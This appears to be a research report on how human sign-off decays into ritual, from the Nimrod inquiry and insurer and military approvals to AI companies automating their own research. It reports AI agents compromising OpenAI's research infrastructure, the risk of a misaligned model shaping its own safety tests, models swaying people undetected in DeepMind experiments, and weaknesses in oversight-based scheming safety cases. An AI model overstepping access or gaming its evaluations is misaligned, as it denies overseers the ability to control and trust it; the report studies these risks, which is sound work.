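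Those who signed also thought *p* was close to zero. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a search for documents to confirm this. But the fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

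Managers also had other priorities that competed with checking. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years while going through repeated reorganisations. The Nimrod's replacement was late, so the ageing aircraft had to keep flying. A manager who delayed the safety case would have had an immediate problem, whereas the fire might never have happened.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He made that judgement with hindsight about a single accident, and accident inquiries do not measure how many hazards other safety cases caught. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases. Haddon-Cave still considered them invaluable when properly used. He recommended giving front-line staff a major role in writing them and renaming them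 "risk cases", so that their writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety.

The ministry responded by creating the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator, a reform designed to end ritual oversight. The ritual evidently survived, because years later the authority complained in its own manual that safety cases were too often just a store of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe.

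### From a clean record to a proof of safety

The Nimrod's reputation grew over three decades. An agent that proposes 200 changes a day could build a similar reputation in weeks, because much of the harm may stay hidden at first. At a harm rate of 0.8%, it proposes 1.6 harmful changes a day. Suppose one in ten of the harmful changes that go live soon causes a visible incident, while the others leave a security hole or a corrupted record that nobody notices for months. The table shows what a manager would see as the company reduces checking.

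| Arrangement | Careful checks a day | Harmful changes stopped | One visible incident about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 72 | 22% | 8.0 working days |
| One engineer | 36 | 11% | 7.0 working days |
| One engineer who signs everything unread | 0 | 0% | 6.3 working days |

In each arrangement, roughly half the weeks pass without a visible incident. After a few quiet weeks, the manager moves one of the two engineers to another project, and nothing seems to get worse. The remaining engineer has half as much time per change, and after some more quiet weeks she stops reading the changes. Again the incident record barely changes. The record is not sensitive enough to show the value of the checks, so both decisions look justified.

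Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the resulting gap between how much people rely on a system and the lower level of reliance that independent evidence warrants. Serious failures are too rare to correct this over-reliance. They offer this as a framework, not a measurement. No one appears to have followed an AI approval step from introduction to decay, so it is unknown how often companies go through the whole sequence.

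The developer can then reuse the approvals as training data. In 250 working days the agent proposes 50,000 changes, of which 400 are harmful. An engineer who makes 36 careful checks a day stops about 43 of the harmful changes and signs the other 357. If the developer trains the next model on her decisions, those 357 changes become examples of good work. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this feedback loop.

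The company may also cite her approvals as evidence of safety. If she never rejects a harmless change, it can truthfully report that a human reviewer approved 99.9% of the agent's proposals. A reader would probably take that as praise for the agent, and the company might use it to justify giving the agent access to more systems. But the approval rate would rise if she read less, reaching 100% if she read nothing.

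### What a signature can still do

A signature can be useful even when the signer checked nothing. Haddon-Cave assigned primary responsibility for the failed safety case to three managers at BAE Systems, three in the ministry's Nimrod team and two at QinetiQ. That would have been harder without formal roles and sign-offs. When many people contribute to a decision and nobody has to approve it, each can plausibly say that someone else was in charge. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way.

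A required signature can also prompt some checking. A manager who knows she may one day have to explain her approval to an inquiry has a reason to request missing evidence or refuse approval. Some organisations may therefore be right to keep a sign-off even if it rarely stops a decision.

This defence works best when the signer could have acted differently. The managers in the Nimrod case had access to the reports, enough time to read them and the authority to reject the work. But the duty engineer has 108 seconds and no say over how many changes she receives, so her signature only records who was on shift, which the company could learn from the rota.

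The person with a comparable choice is the manager who decides how many changes one engineer must review and which ones the agent may make alone. That manager could sign a document that covers the whole arrangement and states the time allowed for each review. An investigator would then know whom to ask why the company allowed 108 seconds for a check that takes ten minutes.

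## What do records from courts, welfare offices, insurers and armies show?

Court files, audits and interviews record some of what happened when organisations put real people in the duty engineer's position. Most of the software was much simpler than an AI agent, and some of it only compared codes against a list. But in each case the software made a proposal, a person had the right to refuse it, and somebody's benefits, bills, freedom or life depended on that person's decision.

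### Sorting Poland's unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Software took eight facts from each person's registration, such as age, gender and time out of work. A clerk then interviewed the person and entered 16 more answers, chosen from standard lists. A formula turned all this into points and recommended a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

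Clerks in Poland seldom overrode the software's recommendations. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an early override rate of just under 1% and later figures below 4%. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the recommendations in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, and they had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the software.

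Even a clerk with plenty of time could have corrected only part of the problem. The law required the profile to suit the person's needs but did not say how to choose one. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that only the software contained the selection rules. Internal ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. They later changed these targets to 70% and 15%, which they expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. They made no statistical estimate of anyone's needs or chances of finding work. The recommendation was therefore largely a decision about rationing money, which officials had made before the clerk met the applicant.

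In Poland, about 30% of the unemployed were assigned to the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction, and job centres offered them little. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to be placed there. The country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention, although officially a human had already made the decision.

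In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system, but on the procedural ground that parliament, not the ministry, should have specified what personal data it used. The government abolished profiling in 2019. By then, 80% of job centres wanted the system changed, and 44% considered it useless in their daily work.

A low override rate alone does not prove that clerks accepted the algorithm's decisions without checking them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the algorithm and had ways of working around it without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought an applicant belonged in another profile could enter different answers until the software assigned that profile, and the record would then show no override. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's decision was final in many offices, while in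 others it was only one part of a broader assessment.

These workarounds may have helped individual applicants, but they hid the formula's mistakes from the ministry and made a person's treatment depend on which clerk she met. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, attributes the quality of such oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had focused on the limits of human attention.

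### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, software marked it for denial as medically unnecessary, and a Cigna doctor signed the denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds.

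Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials. The busiest doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work; at ten minutes each, it would have taken one person about ten years. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. The figures count only denials, so nobody can calculate an override rate from them.

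The cost to each patient was usually a few hundred dollars. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, got a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of the wrong denials. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

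Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. It also describes PxDx as a way to pay correctly coded claims faster. Elsewhere the company has said that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment, and that PxDx does not use AI or an algorithm.

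Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, defended it as a cheap way for Cigna to identify claims it had a right to refuse. If the list correctly states what a plan covers, a computer can check claims against it, and a careful doctor would only add cost. The US public programmes Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims, but they do not refuse payment on medical grounds this way. Cigna's plans also said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Van Terheyden's case shows that the list could be wrong about a patient, which a doctor could discover only by opening the file.

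Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim and half of the original plaintiffs, but let other claims continue. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes him rejecting Cigna's reading of its plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

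The evidence may come out at trial, which the court has scheduled for November 2027. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and its witnesses were giving depositions. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that another suit, over an algorithm called nH Predict at the insurer UnitedHealth, has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information.

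### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's targets without examining the underlying intelligence. They often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer claimed to have added only a "stamp of approval".

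The sample measured the software's accuracy, not how often officers caught its mistakes. If the software was wrong 10% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 people it marked were not militants. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it can't distinguish a militant from a male civilian, so even a conscientious officer would catch almost none of the male civilians this way.

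The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military's and the officers' accounts could both be partly true, since officers under pressure may skip a required examination. The testimony of six anonymous officers can't show how common the 20-second checks were, and outsiders would need the approval records to find out.

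American forces have also sped up such checks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one operator of Maven, the US military's targeting software, could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. This cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Yet soldiers in the same corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and the software only about 60%, so the faster process gave the more accurate humans less time to check each target. These figures don't show how many of the software's mistakes the operator missed.

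### Judges who returned to their habits

By contrast, Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their earlier habits after a 2011 state law required them to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The assessment used a simple points system. Release without money bail became the default for people with a low or moderate score, and a judge who wanted something else had to give a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly and the changes faded over time.

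Reviewers who often override a tool are not necessarily catching its mistakes. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases. The tool's advice therefore had drawbacks too, and it would be just as hasty to conclude that the judges should have followed it. Kentucky replaced the tool in 2013 with another risk assessment.

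### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to compare how people responded to right and wrong recommendations. Call screeners there take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, the fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores it should have displayed. The screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were more likely to go against a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

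A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the software should have calculated. The study therefore doesn't show whether screeners would notice that a correctly calculated score was unfair, for instance because poor families appear more often in county records. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

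| System and its output | What the approver could see | Reported time per case | How often approvers disagreed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres: one of three profiles | The applicant and her answers | No figure, but too little for most clerks | Under 1%, later under 4% | Government abolished it in 2019 |
| Cigna: a denial | Codes and coverage policy, according to Cigna | 1.2 seconds, which Cigna disputes | Unknown | Trial due in November 2027 |
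| Lavender: a suspected militant | Often little beyond the target's sex, according to officers | About 20 seconds, according to officers | Unknown | Military denies that AI identifies militants |
| Kentucky courts: a risk level | The charges and the risk assessment | – | More as old habits returned | New tool in 2013 |
| Allegheny County: a score from 1 to 20 | The caller's report, county records and the score | – | More when the score was wrong | County kept the tool |

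The Allegheny screeners had heard the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's history, so they could form their own view of the case and notice when the score did not fit it. A doctor who sees only codes cannot do that, and neither can an officer who confirms only the target's sex. The screeners had also made these decisions without a score until 2016, so they had the kind of experience that Bainbridge feared later supervisors would lack.

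Polish clerks also had independent information, because they met the applicants. But they had little time to use it, and the targets behind the formula had little to do with any one applicant. Both groups had to take an extra step to disagree, so that step alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The Kentucky judges had information and ample power to disagree, yet they seem to have used that power mostly to keep deciding as they had before. Independent information and authority may be necessary for a useful check, but they don't guarantee one.

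A 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a case closer to the duty engineer's. A human reviewer rejected a malicious code change that an AI agent had proposed. Code reviewers can normally read the changed lines themselves instead of relying on a summary, and a change they reject does not take effect. The incident shows that a reviewer can stop a harmful change, but not how often reviewers do, because a harmful change that a reviewer approves may never lead to a report.

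### When the software writes the analysis

A screener can compare a score with her own impression of a case. General-purpose AI models can now write an analysis of the whole case, which is harder for her to compare with that impression. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines this change in policing, where managers want models to draft reports, sort incoming calls and summarise intelligence.

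Developers can measure how often a tool built for one task, such as estimating the risk of reoffending, is wrong, and for which groups. An officer who uses it does not have to repeat the calculation, but uses what she knows about the person to decide whether the number makes sense. A general-purpose model does the analyst's own work, such as summarising a case. Its summary has no comparable error rate, partly because there are many acceptable ways to summarise a case. A summary can also mislead when every sentence is true, because it leaves out a fact or gives it too little weight.

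To find such an error, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out herself. Relins and Birks argue that if she already knows it, she does not need the model's version, and if she doesn't, she has to repeat the work the model was supposed to save her. They therefore call it incoherent to promise both the full time savings and meaningful human oversight.

The model's stated reasons may not help her either. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that did not reflect what had determined their answers. They also cite a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An officer can often judge a colleague's conclusion by the quality of the reasoning, but a model's good prose is weaker evidence that its conclusion is right.

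Some policies respond by requiring closer review only when the stakes are high. But an incident summary can look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use narrower tools where possible and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers develop ways to test them on specific policing tasks.

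Their paper is an argument and contains no data on how officers review AI-written text. It also overstates the dilemma, because a reviewer can often check a claim without redoing the whole analysis. Suppose a model condenses a 300-page case file into 25 statements, each with a page reference. An officer who spends one minute on each reference can check the summary in 25 minutes, while reading the whole file at two minutes a page would take her ten hours. She would catch invented facts and distorted quotations, but she would miss an alibi that the model left out, so the argument still holds for omissions.

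Records of such reviews will also be harder to interpret than the Polish ones, where a clerk either changes a profile or leaves it alone. An officer who edits a summary may have corrected a serious mistake or only changed the punctuation.

Allegheny's screeners would face the same difficulty if a model answered the calls and wrote up the allegations. A screener who read only the model's account, without hearing the caller, would have much less information to weigh against a wrong score.

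## How far has the loop closed inside AI companies?

AI developers use their own models to build the next ones, and at the largest companies those models already write most of the code that humans review. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on the research work they have handed over to AI. These figures make it possible to see who performs each of the five functions, although the companies disclose more about how much AI does than about how closely anyone checks it.

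### Plans, code and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people at the company still set the research agenda, choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' text output by type of work. Research code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and monitoring training runs (the long computations in which a model learns) had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

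That share measures length, which is a poor guide to influence. A plan may fill one page while the code to test it fills a hundred, so planning would make up a small share even if agents wrote every plan. The evidence that people choose the direction is OpenAI's own statement, though it may well be true.

The companies document coding better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its products, and that the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that such a figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. But the quantity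 of code determines how much a reviewer has to read. If an engineer used to spend a quarter of her time reviewing code and everyone's output grows eightfold, she has half as much time for each line even if she now does nothing but review.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

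A researcher who corrects an agent partway through a task helps shape the result rather than just approving it. Such interventions were still common in the first half of the year, when more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one. When an agent finishes alone, the researcher may only make the request and accept the result, and OpenAI's figures do not show whether she reads the agent's intermediate work.

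The 46% also applies only to tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not to all research. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. If the classifier misses the same mistakes that the agents miss, the report will overstate how often the agents succeed.

Anthropic reports its own progress on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90%. An AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that a human can do that without understanding the outputs. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic on the third of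 a series of steps in adopting AI, where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. Anthropic is pushing towards the fourth step, which Cherny summarised as "The loop is fully closed and most agents are kicked off by Claude."

Some researchers admit that they now read little of the work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and warned that researchers increasingly depend on models even to perceive the world. A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have no choice but to ask one copy of OpenAI's Astra model to read what another produced. These are individuals' remarks, but the workload makes them plausible. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking would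 have to cover more than 12 hours of agent activity per hour, though agents probably spend some of that time waiting for experiments to finish.

### Tests, monitors and the decision to release

AI is also involved in the tests that are supposed to show whether a model is safe. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), published with the model, says Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the tests this way. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, but warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

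This goes a step beyond a model assessing its own work, because the model also helps to build the test that measures it. A fault such as a test that gives every model a score of zero would be easy to spot, but a repair that made the model fail a few dangerous tasks it could do would be much harder to notice. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened.

People still have the final say, and at OpenAI they have exercised it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted the Astra model further because of early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power researchers allocated to Astra-class models in these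 workloads fell by 59% in a week, though increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop.

Human approval is more than a ritual if it can halt a company's most important model, as it did in July. But that pause followed a security failure, so it does not show whether anyone would stop a model whose tests found no problems.

| Function | What the companies have disclosed | What outsiders can only infer |
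|---|---|---|
| Proposing research | People set priorities, according to OpenAI | How much the agents' summaries influence those priorities |
| Writing code | AI writes 75% or more | How much of it a person reads |
| Testing and monitoring | Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug its own tests; OpenAI's agents monitor training runs | Whether this has distorted any result |
| Assessing risk | Anthropic uses tests, staff surveys and its own judgement | How much of the risk reports AI drafts |
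| Recommending and approving a release | People decide, according to OpenAI | Whether they could form a view without the models' analysis |

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess, among other things, the danger of automating its own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

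By August Anthropic's tests had become less useful too. Benzinga (2026) reported that the most concrete ones had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements, and that the company had become less confident in its assessment. The company still said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.)

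Anthropic was less definite in a confidential version of the August report, as Brinsa (2026) shows by comparing the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the confidential one, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

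METR also made its own estimate, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two.

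*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders would have struggled to find the main result because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

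None of this suggests that Claude wrote the misleading sentence in August. Anthropic had set the threshold at two and described an estimate of almost two as less than two. Companies described figures in this way long before AI. Anthropic also gave METR the confidential version, so it was not hiding the issue from everyone. On 10 November it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had told investors in the week of METR's publication that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's influence on that decision is unclear.

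Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, effective labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, to between four and nine times its old level. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten times. The model is rough, but its result is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

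Human reading speed has not kept up, so the people who check this work are probably as short of time as the duty engineer.

### A safety case that assumed oversight

Google DeepMind relied on human oversight in its 2025 safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on. Based on tests, DeepMind argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

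DeepMind reasoned by analogy with human employees that an AI would need such exceptional stealth. Ordinary supervision, it argued, has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill to do the same.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested this argument by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. In one of their three "counter-cases", they challenged the reliance on human oversight. They found that DeepMind had not specified who reviews the AI's work, who can approve or stop an action, or how quickly. They also doubted the analogy with employees, because AI systems work faster and can produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of one model may fail in the same way at once. Companies also have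 economic reasons to supervise AI systems less as trust grows. In DeepMind's experiments, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

Their last point is that if AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logs that will later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer independent of what it oversees, and a misaligned model could attack it. What Anthropic disclosed about Opus 4.6 is a mild case of this.

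Barrett and colleagues also give examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents that ordinary controls failed to stop, so a harmful change that looked routine could presumably have got through too. But these examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight's loss falls short of that. The safety case was also about deliberate sabotage, which may require many successful steps before anyone notices.

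The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so details missing from the published case may exist inside the company. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. DeepMind had itself listed several of the weaknesses they expanded on. They still seem right that the published argument fails to establish effective oversight, because DeepMind had promised threat modelling and examples but gave a short paragraph of reasoning instead.

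### Assessors inside the building

Outsiders can judge a company's oversight better if they have inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

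| Arrangement | Access | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | The published case and a few clarifications | DeepMind could comment on a draft |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and did neither |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
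| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| Four organisations embedded at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Better access for outside reviewers can leave the public with less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review, under a possible veto, but Anthropic removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial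 interests. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence.

Readers of that assessment have to trust METR much as the duty engineer trusts her agent. They are still better off than with Anthropic's account alone, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and corrected one of the company's claims. But METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic gave it free use of AI. METR used the AI mostly to analyse data, so a blind spot in the AI could have affected the assessment too.

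The embedded assessors reopen two of the five functions, since they can assess risks for themselves and check the company's safety confirmations. They have already done so at Anthropic, with some effect. OpenAI's arrangement could achieve as much, but a warning that appears a month after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it. Barrett and colleagues reopened less, because they could test DeepMind's reasoning but not the facts behind it.

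None of these arrangements gives an assessor the right to stop a release. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the assessors have good epistemic access but only indirect causal power, because they rely on directors, regulators or customers to act on what they publish. The companies can also change the conditions of the assessors' access later.

### When a company no longer needs its staff

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes where such a process could lead. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which gives people leverage even where their formal rights are weak.

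If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in these roles, each company or state has a reason to use it, and those that refuse fall behind. These institutions then have less need to respond to what people want. When people lose influence in one area, this can also speed up losses in another, for example when companies that profit from AI use it to lobby for rules that favour more AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI rebelling or scheming. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

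Researchers at an AI company can now refuse to work on a model they consider dangerous, or resign. If three of a team's ten researchers leave, the team loses about 30% of its labour. But if agents do 90% of the work and the remaining seven researchers can direct them all, the team loses about 3%. The company would then have less reason to listen to researchers who object, even though their formal rights had not changed.

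One objection is that if AI systems reliably do what their users want, people can use them to follow what institutions are doing and defend their own interests, and they would have time to react to a gradual loss. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that noticing a problem does not solve it when every company fears being the first to slow down. A second objection is that retired people keep their votes and property even though they supply no labour. This is a serious counterexample, though younger relatives and voters who still work may be part of what protects them. A third is that Norway has both oil and a healthy democracy, but it built the democracy before it found the oil.

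The argument also relies mostly on analogy, and no one has measured how quickly leverage declines as AI takes over work. OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers still have plenty of leverage, since agents fail or need help with most tasks of more than two hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development. But the agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

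Governments could require a human to approve important decisions. That would preserve the approver's job, but she would keep her leverage only if the company could not replace her with someone more willing to sign.

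## What does the law require of the person who signs?

Several governments require a human to take part in important decisions. Their laws place hardly any duties on the person who signs and almost all of them on the organisations that build or use the software. Those organisations' duties often depend on whether the human actually decides or is merely present, and lawmakers and courts have distinguished the two in different ways.

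### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly, as a refusal of credit does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

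Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if someone is merely paid to click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. As an example of reviewers without authority, the EDPS cites the British exams regulator Ofqual, which adjusted grades with an algorithm in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

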